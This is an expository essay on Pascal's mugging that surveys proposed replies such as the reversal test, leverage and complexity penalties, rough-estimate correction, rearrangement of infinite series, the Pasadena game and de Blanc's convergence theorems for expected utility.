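He is right that the wording of a threat does not settle how paying will affect the person who makes it, but this doesn't show that the possibilities cancel. Police officers know something about people who make threats, and they would probably conclude either that paying helps or that it harms. They would be very unlikely to find the two effects equal to nine or ten digits. With Yudkowsky's mugger there are no experts to ask, so the agent has a much weaker basis for the same judgement, and far more depends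 on it.

### The reversal test

In *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user Sanjay turns the pairing reply into a rule of thumb called the Reversal/Inconsistency Test. If an argument seems to support two incompatible actions equally well, one should treat it as a Pascal's mugging and ignore it. In his version of Bostrom's case, the mugger promises Pascal 10 quadrillion units of utility for his wallet. But there might be an "anti-mugger" who will give Pascal 100 quadrillion units for refusing, and Sanjay sees no reason to favour the mugger just because he is the one talking.

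A commenter responded with the example of an ordinary mugger, a man with a gun who says he will kill you unless you give him your wallet. He might be planning to kill you only if you do hand it over, but you know enough about the world to think this less likely, so you should hand it over. The commenter thought the same reasoning applied to Pascal's mugger. Someone else objected that the reversed story about the gunman is clearly less plausible than the original, but the reversed stories about Pascal's mugger are not.

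If the man instead holds a strange device that he calls a ray gun, you will doubt that it works. But if it does work, he is still more likely to fire it at you if you refuse, because he still wants your wallet. Your doubt about the weapon lowers the probability of being shot by the same proportion whether you refuse or comply, so the ratio of the two probabilities doesn't change. The ratio moves towards one only when the man's motives are strange too, as they may be with an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

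A low probability and a strange motive have different effects. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers that would each cost him his pocket change. A shifty man promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, but he would refuse the man's and accept the warlord's.

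He grants that the warlord could be lying, and might dump the medicine in the ocean whether or not it snows. That possibility makes her offer less valuable, but it does not cancel it. To cancel it, she would have to be just as likely to release the medicine because he had refused to pay, and nothing we know about warlords suggests that. Her offer is a long shot mainly because of the weather. (Kaczmarek's own explanation of the difference is that the spell would overturn his understanding of the world, which he takes as a reason to ignore it, not as a reason to think that it cancels.)

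Another of Sanjay's examples shows that the test can fail when doing nothing is also dangerous. Cassie has made a hundred specific and varied predictions, all correct, and now predicts that her country will probably explode and kill everyone. The only way to save it is for every able-bodied adult to stamp the correct foot at the same time, but nobody knows which foot that is. A politician proposes the left. Sanjay dismisses the proposal because it is as likely to destroy the country as to save it. A commenter pointed out that if the explosion is otherwise 70 to 90 per cent likely, stamping would reduce the danger to 50 per cent. Sanjay replied that he could no longer remember his reasoning. The commenter seems to be right, since an act that is as likely to destroy the country as to save it can still be much better than doing nothing.

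Sanjay also applies his test to AI safety research, from the viewpoint of someone who thinks human-level AI has only a 10⁻¹² chance of arriving in the next 200 years. He says research done so early might easily make AI less safe. The commenter who described the gunman answered that people who work towards a goal are generally more likely to bring it closer than to set it back. This argument, like the argument from a promise, uses what someone is trying to do as evidence of what will happen.

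Another commenter objected that the test works only if the mugger and the anti-mugger are almost exactly equally likely. Some philosophers think that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always a reason, however small, to believe it. Even if they are almost certainly wrong, we should not be completely certain of that, so we should give a slight edge to testimony we hear over testimony we make up. In the first row of the table, a credence of one in ten million that the philosophers are right, with a ratio of 2 if they are and 1 if they are not, would make the offer worth 1,000.

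Sanjay answered that he had invented the anti-mugger himself, so he could make its reward large enough to outweigh the edge. The reply was that, by the same reasoning, expected utility would never justify doing anything. Before giving to an animal charity, for example, you can always imagine a demon who will torture everyone on Earth if you do, and you can make the torture as bad as you like.

Sanjay's mistake is to increase the possible reward for refusing but not for paying. If there might be a being who gives 100 quadrillion units for refusing, there might also be one who gives 100 quadrillion for paying. Nobody has claimed that either exists, so if opposite possibilities cancel in the absence of evidence, these two do. That leaves the mugger's promise of 10 quadrillion for paying, which is still slightly more likely to be true than the opposite possibility, 10 quadrillion for refusing,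 if his words are any evidence at all.

### Telling honest muggers from dishonest ones

The agent may also misread her evidence. In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal is delighted with his bargain and plans to accept similar offers from any muggers he meets the next day. His friend Arnauld warns him that it is hard to judge people in a dark alley. A small mistake about the probability that a mugger is honest could matter a great deal, since a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth 100 days if that probability is 10⁻¹⁶, but only a tenth of a day if it is 10⁻¹⁹.

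They begin with a simple model. Going by how they look, half of the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal is hopeless at telling which is which. Whatever he concludes about a particular mugger, the average chance that the man is honest is

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day. Each mugger asks for his estimate and then promises enough happy days to make the deal look like a 50 per cent profit. If Pascal's estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. By the average chance, this is worth only about 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should plan to refuse. But if his estimate is 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth more than 7,500. Pascal should therefore plan to turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest, because a very low estimate is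 probably too low and also brings a much larger promise, a result he calls bizarre.

Pascal objects that if he knows his impressions are worthless, he should ignore them and keep to the average. Arnauld accepts this for the simple model. But in real life Pascal has some ability to judge who is trustworthy, so he should give his impressions some weight, and he may give them too much or too little.

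Allowing for such mistakes protects Pascal only from small offers. In the simple model, he should divide an offer's apparent value by almost exactly two when his estimate is the higher one, so an offer that seems to be worth 100 days is still worth about 50. Arnauld suggests that people may have a stronger tendency to overestimate tiny probabilities. If someone's estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the errors balance on a logarithmic scale but not in expected utility. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value. Pascal should correct for this, but any correction is finite, so a large enough offer will still be worth accepting.

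Russell's muggers either keep their promises or do nothing, so the dialogue is about the size of p and not about whether q equals it. But the same reasoning applies to whether they are equal. An agent who cannot tell muggers who keep such promises from muggers who do the reverse should disregard her impression of this particular man and use the likelihood ratio she would expect for such speeches in general. If that ratio is even slightly above one and her priors were equal, p is still larger than q. The mugger can make up for a small difference by promising more, unless a bigger promise is also harder to believe.

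## Whether probability falls faster than the stakes rise

If a bigger promise is harder to believe, the agent may be able to refuse without any help from cancellation. Suppose her credence in the mugger's promise, once she has heard it, is never more than k/V, where V is the stake and k is a fixed number. Then pV is at most k. The mirror possibility can only reduce this, because q cannot be negative, so

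V(p − q) ≤ pV ≤ k.

If the cost c of paying is more than k, the agent should therefore refuse, whatever the value of q. Suppose k is 1 and the mugger wants five dollars. The agent's credence in a promise worth 10³⁰ is then at most 10⁻³⁰, so the promise adds at most 1 to the value of paying. She should refuse even if she is certain that nobody would punish her for paying.

A limit on pV helps even if it is higher than the cost. With p fixed, paying breaks even when q is smaller than p by a share of c/(pV), which shrinks towards zero as the stake grows. If pV never exceeds k, the share never falls below c/k. With a k of 500 and a cost of 5, the opposite possibilities need to match only to within one per cent to stop paying from being worthwhile, whether the mugger promises 10³⁰ or 3^^^^3. If qV never exceeds k either, a negative remainder can't be larger than k in size, so the agent would not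 have to give up everything she owns to avoid typing QWERTYUIOP.

### Large numbers with short descriptions

The complexity prior sets no such limit, because a promise can grow enormously without taking many more bits to describe. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calculates how large a complexity penalty would have to be to offset the stakes. If the mugger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, 332 bits is enough, since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A complete description of the mugger's home universe, its laws of physics and his reasons for making the offer could well be longer than that. But if he offers to save a googolplex lives, the description would have to be about a googol bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and his story is not plausibly that complicated.

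3^^^^3 is much larger than a googolplex and takes only a few symbols to write, so it adds very little to the length of the mugger's story. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's 10¹⁸ happy days are too few to show the problem, since he would readily put the chance that a stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸.

### Credence that falls with the promise

Bostrom's mugger asks Pascal how likely the mugger is to keep any promise he might make, and names the promise only after Pascal has answered. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares this with a game in which you name a number n, then I name a number m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. I can always pick a larger number than yours, so you should not agree to go first. Pascal should likewise wait to hear the promise, and give less credence to larger ones. He did so earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger was offering money, and Baumann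 points out that the mugger did not object. If Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, his credence in a promise of m happy days would have to stay below 1/m for him to keep it.

The main objection appears in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on LessWrong. A man who promises a lot of money may not have it, but magic that can produce any number of happy days has no such limit. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver should then depend on whether the magic exists, not on how much of it the mugger promises to use. A commenter replied that the content of the promise matters, because a mugger who promised only a card trick would probably succeed. The answer was that an ordinary card trick needs no magic, and a card trick done by magic is no more likely than the magic itself.

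The objection is hard to escape. If the mugger can and will deliver any number of days, he will deliver m days, so Pascal's credence in a promise of m days cannot be lower than his credence in this unlimited power. If his credence in the promise must stay below 1/m for every m, his credence in the power must be zero. One commenter accepted this, arguing that anyone who disagrees will lose all their money. But no evidence can ever raise a credence of zero, which is also the drawback of assigning one to invented gods.

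Pascal might instead treat the size of the promise as evidence that the man is lying. But this would lower his credence from 10⁻¹⁶ to 1/3^^^^3 only if honest magicians were, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3 times less likely than other people to name that number.

The rules of probability may make credence fall fast enough to offset the rising stakes. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, also on LessWrong, begins with f(N), the prior probability that giving $1,000 to a stranger will save exactly N beings. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If f never rises as N grows, each of the first N values is at least f(N), so N × f(N) is at most 1, and this product must shrink towards zero as N grows. Hearing the stranger's request multiplies the probability by at most 1 divided by the chance of hearing it. At a gathering of philosophers, where such requests are more likely, that factor may be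 below 100. If so, the offer is worth less than the $1,000 it costs when N is large enough.

Commenters questioned the claim that f never rises. A short program can print 3^^^^3 but not most numbers of a similar size, and one commenter argued that universes are like programs in this way. Someone might build a powerful enough computer, contact a person inside a simulation running on it, and threaten to kill 3^^^^3 people because that number is easy to make up. Each step is unlikely, but their combined probability is still far greater than 1/3^^^^3. The reply was that such an f leads to odd results, because the mugger could make his claim more believable by adding one more victim. That would be odd if the number were a count of natural events, but here somebody chooses it and may prefer a number that is easy to make up.

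The argument also fails if the mugger promises to save *at least* N beings. Suppose f(N) is proportional to 1/(N(log N)²). These probabilities have a finite sum, but the chance of saving N or more falls only about as fast as 1/log N, so N times that chance grows without limit.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to give the mugger's claim a low probability that does not depend on how the mugger's powers work. According to LessWrong's page on *Pascal's Mugging*, only one in 3^^^^3 people can be in a unique position to decide whether 3^^^^3 others exist, so the agent should find it very surprising to be that person. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a *leverage penalty*. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Pascal's Mugging* puts the chance of having the power to affect 10ⁿ people at roughly 1 in 10ⁿ, so the mugger cannot make the offer more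 attractive by promising to affect more people.

Yudkowsky gives a more careful version. He supposes that at most ten people can be solely responsible for any event, and that others can decide a given person's fate on at most ten occasions. A population of M people then contains at most 100M cases of one person deciding another's fate. Anyone with power over N people accounts for N of those cases, so at most 100M/N people, or a 100/N share of the population, can have that much power. An agent who knows nothing yet about which member she is should therefore have a credence of at most 100/N that she has such power. This last step applies the principle of indifference to people instead of to opposite possibilities.

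The leverage penalty limits pV to 100 lives, but that is still worth far more than five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines an agent who assigns a probability of 1/3^^^3 to the mugger's saving 3^^^3 people. By paying five dollars, she would save one life in expectation. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 20 bits to describe, the limit falls from 100 lives to about a ten-thousandth of a life. An agent who would spend up to $5,000 to save a life would pay at most about 50 cents for that, so she would refuse to give the mugger five dollars.

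Hanson's reason applies better to Yudkowsky's mugger than to Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger promises the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky also states the penalty in terms of events instead of people. That version may cover Bostrom's case, because a single decision that determines what happens on 10¹⁸ later days is as unusual as a person who controls 10¹⁸ others.

Any penalty also needs some reason to think it is true. In 2007, Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that would take a lot of time and memory to compute, but asked in *Pascal's Mugging*, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" To justify the combined penalty, he speculates that every computable universe might exist, that simpler universes have a larger share of reality, and that each universe's share is divided among its events. An event in a universe with N events and a K-bit program would then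 get a share of 2⁻ᴷ/N. He stresses how confused he is about this.

### Pascal's Muggle

A leverage penalty still allows an agent to believe in some very large stakes. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within our reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this future depends on the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send us about a million bits a second.

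No human being could receive enough evidence to believe a mugger who claims that a googolplex lives are at stake. Yudkowsky's example is a "Pascal's Muggle", who thinks there is a one in a googolplex chance that she can save a googolplex people, so she refuses to pay. The sky then opens to show the mugger at a keyboard, with a button that he says will save them all, and other people in the street evidently see it too. She now believes that he has extraordinary powers, but she is still sure he is lying about the googolplex people. To change her mind, she would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if he were honest than if he were lying. She can't get it, because the chance that her neurons accidentally rearranged themselves to fake the evidence is always greater than one in a googolplex.

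The Muggle makes the same mistake about physics. A colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. If they are right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, so people alive now could affect whether those people exist. The Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong. The colleague tries to save them by suggesting that the effects of the Muggle's actions on that future might cancel out to about the googolth decimal place. The Muggle replies that so few people will live before that future begins that each of them must have at least about a ten-trillionth of the influence over it.

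This problem affects every proposal to keep pV below a fixed limit. Suppose seeing the gap in the sky would make an agent 50 per cent confident in the mugger's promise. Her credence in the promise now must then be at least half her credence that she will see the gap. Even if she gives that only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, p is at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, which is far too high when the stake is a googolplex. To keep the limit for every stake, there must be some promises that no evidence available to a human being could make her believe.

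A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* tried to avoid this by proposing an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which limits probability times utility for each state of knowledge but allows new evidence to raise the limit. Someone replied that the mugger's words are also new evidence, so he might raise the limit just by naming larger numbers. The commenter considered using one limit for every state of knowledge, but noted that the agent could then never believe in a sufficiently large good, even if it were real.

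Yudkowsky found that an agent with a leverage penalty might still pay the mugger if she sees the sky open. He assumes this sight is at least a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. It therefore raises her credence from 1/3^^^3 to at least 10⁹/3^^^3, so the offer to save 3^^^3 lives has an expected value of at least a billion lives. Offering 3^^^4 lives instead would not change that value, because a larger promise doesn't raise the limit on pV as evidence does. Yudkowsky thinks paying is less stupid than refusing, but he is nervous that she would pay while almost certain that it will do no good.

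Yudkowsky himself would question the prior. Before any demonstration he would refuse to pay, and he accepts that this commits him to a credence of about 1/3^^^3 in the mugger's story. But someone with well-calibrated priors should almost never see strong evidence for something she gave a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance. If the sky opened, he would decide that his prior had been too low, and he would pay. The mugger objects that if this evidence would convince him, his credence must already be high enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent, but thinks that is acceptable for anyone without infinite computing power. A mathematician who sees a useful lemma may become much more confident in a theorem that already followed from her axioms, and he thinks priors can change in a similar way, but only if he sees the evidence and doesn't just imagine it.

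This seems a sensible way to behave, but the mugger's inference is valid. An agent who follows Yudkowsky does not have one consistent set of probabilities, so no single value of p both satisfies the limit and explains why she would change her mind. Yudkowsky calls the combined penalty his best current idea, and later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

### Correcting rough estimates

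In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky proposed another way to make large promises less valuable. He was writing for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and worried about donors who rely on very rough estimates of how much good a donation will do. He compared the problem to rating beers on a website that treats each beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, well below the 4.70 of a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

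In the mugging, Karnofsky supposes that experience has given the agent a normal (bell-shaped) prior for the value of her actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. To combine the prior with the estimate, she weights each by 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

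[1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X] / [1 + 1/X²] = X/(X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. The corrected value never exceeds 0.5, and it falls as the estimate rises above 1. Karnofsky contrasts this with an agent who assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is worthless. This agent only divides the estimate by 10,000, so a large enough promise will still persuade her.

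In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that rough estimates need correcting, but denied that the right distribution for the mugging is log-normal (one in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve). Karnofsky replied that he considered normal and log-normal distributions more reasonable approximations here than Ord did, and that most of his arguments did not depend on them.

The limit on the value of an offer depends on such details. Karnofsky says his analysis extends to log-normal distributions if one works with logarithms. Suppose the prior is centred on a value of 1, and the prior and the error have the same fixed spread. The agent should then average the logarithms of 1 and the estimate X, which gives a corrected value of √X. A promise of 10⁶⁰ becomes 10³⁰, and the mugger can raise the corrected value without limit by promising more. The correction that Russell describes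 sets no limit either, because the errors in his model do not grow with the size of the promise. Karnofsky's calculation gives a limit because the error is always as large as the promise.

The normal version also has the Muggle's problem. Suppose the agent measures an action's value as X, and the standard deviation of the error is only a thousandth of X. The corrected value is then X/(1 + X²/10⁶). If X is a billion units, she would value the action at about a thousandth of a unit, despite having excellent evidence.

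### The mugger's colleagues

In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Hiller and Hasan have Pascal refuse to name a single probability and offer a function instead. He says that the probability of the mugger's delivering x days of bliss, if he promises them, is

1/[10⁶(x + 1,000)].

The probability that the mugger delivers on a promise of one day is about one in a billion. For a promise of x days, the probability multiplied by x is always less than one millionth, so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then asks Pascal to include his uncertainty about what the promise will be. Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of x days is 1/2ˣ. Summing over every possible x makes the offer worth about two billionths of a day.

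The mugger now introduces his Boss, who says that if he would have promised x days, another 2ˣ people just like him are silently promising the same. Each is as likely to deliver as he is, so Pascal must multiply each term in his sum by 2ˣ. This cancels the 1/2ˣ, and the terms become

x/[10⁶(x + 1,000)].

As x grows, these terms approach one millionth instead of zero, so their sum grows without limit. Pascal thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 quadrillion chance that the story about the colleagues is true, but dividing every term by 1,000 quadrillion does not make the sum finite. Limiting the value of each possibility therefore does not keep the sum finite if infinitely many possibilities can each come close to that limit.

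Pascal can fix this by replacing x in the denominator of his function with 2ˣ. The sum is then about 5 hundred-millionths of a day, even if the story about the colleagues is certainly true. The mugger objects that this change is ad hoc, because Pascal accepted the first function until he saw its consequences. He adds that the Boss may have even greater powers. Pascal admits that he has no independent reason for choosing the new function.

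He sums up his position as a four-way dilemma. If his probabilities have a lower limit above zero, the mugger can promise enough to overcome it. If they fall at the same rate as the promises rise, the colleagues make the sum infinite. If they fall exponentially faster, and he changes them again whenever the mugger adds to the story, his choice of function is ad hoc. He could refuse to give any probabilities, but he has no independent reason for that either, and he may then have to wonder whether he can give probabilities for anything.

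The second option may be better than he thinks. He has accepted that each colleague is as likely to deliver as the mugger, however many colleagues there are. If he applied his limit to the total number of days promised, 2ˣ people promising x days each would be worth no more than one person promising x × 2ˣ days, which is worth less than a millionth of a day. Weighting each total by 1/2ˣ would also keep the whole sum below a millionth of a day. But he needs a reason to judge the promises by their total, and of these proposals, only Hanson's argument about unique positions provides one.

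Hiller and Hasan turn instead to the many-muggers reply, so that Pascal does not have to find the right function relating probability to stakes. Yudkowsky, by contrast, adopts the penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*. He still thinks the mugger's words must leave some remainder after opposite possibilities are weighed against each other, and he adopts the penalty because he sees no other way to stop that remainder from deciding what he does.

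## Adding up infinitely many pairs

A limit on pV constrains each possibility separately, but an agent who considers every possibility also has to add them up. Suppose that for every whole number n ≥ 1, paying might bring a gain of 2ⁿ or a loss of 2ⁿ, each with a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. She has a 1/4 chance of gaining 2 and a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/8 chance of gaining 4 and a 1/8 chance of losing 4, and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, every gain is matched by an equally likely loss of the same size, and probability times stake is always 1/2. In *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) call a version with payoffs twice as large the Symmetric St. Petersburg.

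Each gain adds one half to the expected utility of paying, and each loss subtracts one half. If the agent matches every gain with the loss of the same size, each pair sums to zero and so does the total. But she could also match the gain of 4 with the loss of 2, the gain of 8 with the loss of 4, and so on. Each of these pairs also sums to zero, but the gain of 2 is left unmatched, so the total is now one half.

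| Matching | What is left over | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gain n with loss n | nothing | 0 |
| Gain n + 1 with loss n | the first gain | 1/2 |
| Gain n with loss n + 1 | the first loss | −1/2 |
| Gain 2n with loss n | every odd-numbered gain | grows without limit |

If all the stakes were a hundred times larger, the first gain would be worth 50. An agent asked for five dollars would then refuse under the first matching and pay under the second, even though the gamble is the same.

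This is a problem for Hiller and Hasan's many-muggers reply. Their Stranger says that Pascal can ignore a series of remote possibilities if he can match it one-to-one with a symmetrical series on the other side of the choice. This condition is too weak, because the second row of the table pairs every loss with its own gain and still leaves one gain unpaired. Elsewhere the Stranger requires partners to have the same probability *and* the same reward, which is better. It rules out the shifted matching, which pairs a 1/8 chance of gaining 4 with a 1/4 chance of losing 2, where only the product of probability and amount is the same. The matching can't be shifted within a group that shares a probability and a reward either, because each group is finite. For example, at most eight mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/8.

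The stricter condition therefore selects the first row, but it does not show that the first row gives the expected utility. Hiller and Hasan infer their conclusion from the pairs by claiming that the two sets have equal total expected value. In this example, each total is an infinite sum of halves, so both are infinite. Two infinite totals cannot settle what to do about five dollars, any more than a single infinite reward could, and both would still be infinite if the mugger added one more gain. The Stranger also relies on equal totals when the mugger claims to have a bigger sink, so that part of his answer works only if the totals are finite.

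### When the order matters

For a gamble with payoffs v and probabilities p, the order of addition makes no difference if the sum of p × |v| is finite, where |v| is the size of the gain or loss. Mathematicians call such a series *absolutely convergent*. Vallentyne and Lauwers give an example in which the positive terms are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 4/3, and the negative terms are −1/2, −1/8, −1/32 and so on, which add up to −2/3, so the total is 2/3 in every order. They also allow infinite totals, so for them the sum is well defined unless the gains and the losses both have infinite totals.

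Pairing is safe when the series converges absolutely. If the probabilities stay the same as in the first example but the stakes grow as 1.5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the gains total 1.5 and the losses −1.5. If the agent shifts the matching by one place, the first gain, worth 3/8, is still left over. But each later gain is now worth less than its matched loss, and these shortfalls add up to exactly 3/8, so the total is zero under either matching.

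A series is *conditionally convergent* if it has a finite sum in some order but the sizes of its terms add up to infinity. Riemann proved that such a series can be rearranged to converge to any number. Blass, Brendle and colleagues (2016) add that small changes to his argument give rearrangements that grow without limit in either direction, or oscillate. To reach a chosen target, one adds positive terms until the running total passes it, then negative terms until the total falls below it, and repeats. There are always enough terms of each sign left to cross the target again, and the overshoots shrink because the terms do. In the gamble with stakes of 2ⁿ, the terms never shrink, so a running total that adds one term at a time never settles in any order. The table gets its totals only by combining terms into pairs first.

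Checking each case separately can mislead in other problems too. *Exchange paradox* examines a puzzle in which two players receive envelopes containing different amounts of money, and any given amount is as likely to go to one player as to the other. Whatever amount a player finds, he can expect to gain by swapping, but so can his opponent. The paper argues that a decision to swap has to rest on the sum of all these expectations, and that the series has no meaningful sum.

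### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, built a gamble whose expected utility is conditionally convergent. In their Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the terms are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

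which add up to ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Now take one positive term followed by two negative ones:

(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + … = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ….

Each term of the new series is half the corresponding term of the old one, so the total is half of ln 2, or about 0.35. Repeatedly adding two positive terms and then one negative term gives a total of about 1.04. If a turn costs 0.5, playing is worthwhile under the first and third orders but not the second.

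Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the coin tosses as the natural order for adding up the payoffs. In their example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the payoffs are on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. Somebody drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. Each outcome still has the same payoff, so the game has not changed. This seems a strong argument, and it applies even more clearly to remote possibilities about muggers and deities, which do not come in any order.

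The game also prevents the agent from making comparisons that should be easy. The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game whatever happens, so it is clearly better, but neither has an expected utility to compare. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson imagine someone who is choosing between pizza and Chinese food and has a tiny credence that each choice will lead to a round of the Pasadena game. That credence is enough to leave both meals without an expected utility.

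### Agents who consider every computable possibility

One might hope that a sensible prior would make the series converge. The complexity prior does not, as de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. His agent faces an unknown function that turns one whole number into another. She has tested finitely many inputs and is wondering whether to try a new one, and her utility depends on the output. De Blanc makes two assumptions about her:

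- She gives positive probability to every computable function that fits her results, and a computer can work out a positive minimum for each of these probabilities from the function's program.
- Her utility has no limit in size, and it is always at least as large as some other unlimited function that a computer can calculate.

The expected utility of every untested input then fails to converge. If all the programs are listed in order, the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the new input overtakes every computable function of x infinitely often. The minimum probabilities are computable, so they cannot shrink fast enough to offset this growth. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a probability times utility with an absolute value of at least 1. The terms of the Pasadena game shrink towards zero and so have a sum in some orders, but these terms have no sum in any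 order. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded, meaning that it has an upper and a lower limit.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent who acts and observes forever and chooses a whole policy. Her utility depends on everything she will perceive. If it is unbounded above in a way that a computer can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If it is unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is either undefined or −∞. If both are true, it is undefined. The pairing reply matches unlimited gains with unlimited losses, so for this agent it makes the expected utility of both paying and refusing undefined.

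De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption may be that the agent cares only about her perceptions, which he compares to caring about how you perceive your family rather than about your family. Bostrom's Pascal would experience his happy days, so the assumption fits his case, but the victims in Yudkowsky's mugging live outside the simulation, so the 2009 theorem does not directly cover them. An agent could also avoid the result by considering fewer environments or by having a utility function that no computer can compute. For example, if she valued a series of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, her utility would be unbounded but every policy would have a finite expected utility. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy.

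Yudkowsky's combined penalty also avoids the problem, because it violates the assumption about minimum probabilities. Under this penalty, a hypothesis with a K-bit program contributes at most about 100 × 2⁻ᴷ lives to the expected value, however many lives are at stake. In the standard version of the complexity prior, the weights 2⁻ᴷ add up to no more than 1, so the gains and the losses each total at most about 100 lives, and the order in which they are added does not change the sum.

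Even if the sum converges, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function for which the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. Its version of AIXI therefore needs a continuous utility function.

### Cutting the gamble off at both ends

Several philosophers have tried to extend expected utility to gambles like these. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran suggests that a game's payoffs over many plays may constrain the value of a single play. A game has a *weak expectation* of v if, over a large enough number of plays fixed in advance, the average payoff is almost certain to be as close to v as one likes. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2 but no strong expectation, which would require the running average to settle at a value with probability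 1. A player free to stop at any time could almost certainly make as large a profit as she wanted, whatever the price of each play.

Vallentyne and Lauwers give a two-part test for whether a gamble has a finite weak expectation. First, the gamble's expected utility, counting every payoff larger than M in size as zero, must approach a fixed number as M grows. Second, the gamble must have *thin tails*, which means that M times the chance of a payoff larger than M in size must shrink to zero as M grows.

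The mirrored gamble with stakes of 2ⁿ passes the first part, since ignoring payoffs beyond plus or minus M removes each gain together with its mirror loss, and the average of the rest is always zero. But it fails the second, because the chance of a payoff larger than 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, and multiplying the two gives 1 however large n is. Over many plays, one enormous gain or loss can outweigh everything else, so the average does not settle near zero. Vallentyne and Lauwers would say only that the gamble's value lies somewhere between −∞ and ∞.

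Easwaran's *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014) went further with the *principal value* of a gamble, which is the number that the symmetric cut approaches as M grows, whether or not the tails are thin. The mirrored gamble has a principal value of zero, as the pairing reply requires, but the total may not approach a single number once the agent has to pay for the gamble. Suppose the stakes are 100 × 2ⁿ and the price is five. Each net gain is five less than the stake, and each net loss is five more. A cut at exactly 100 × 2ⁿ keeps the nth gain and drops the nth loss, so for large n the total is close to 45. A cut five units further out includes the nth loss as well, and the total falls to about −5. The total keeps alternating between these values as M grows, so the agent cannot use it to decide whether to pay.

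She could count payoffs beyond M as plus or minus M instead of dropping them. The total would then settle at −5, but she would need a reason to prefer this method. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. This objection would apply to the mugging because the mugger usually makes his offer only once.

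### Comparing the acts state by state

Mark Colyvan proposed comparing acts directly, without first giving each one an expected utility. In each possible state of the world, subtract the utility of refusing from the utility of paying, multiply by the probability of the state, and add up the results:

relative expected utility = Σ pᵢ(uᵢ − wᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and uᵢ and wᵢ are the utilities of paying and refusing in that state. The agent should pay if the sum is positive. This ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, because the difference is one dollar in every state. It also lets the diner choose between pizza and Chinese food, if the unwanted round of the Pasadena game would turn out the same way after either meal.

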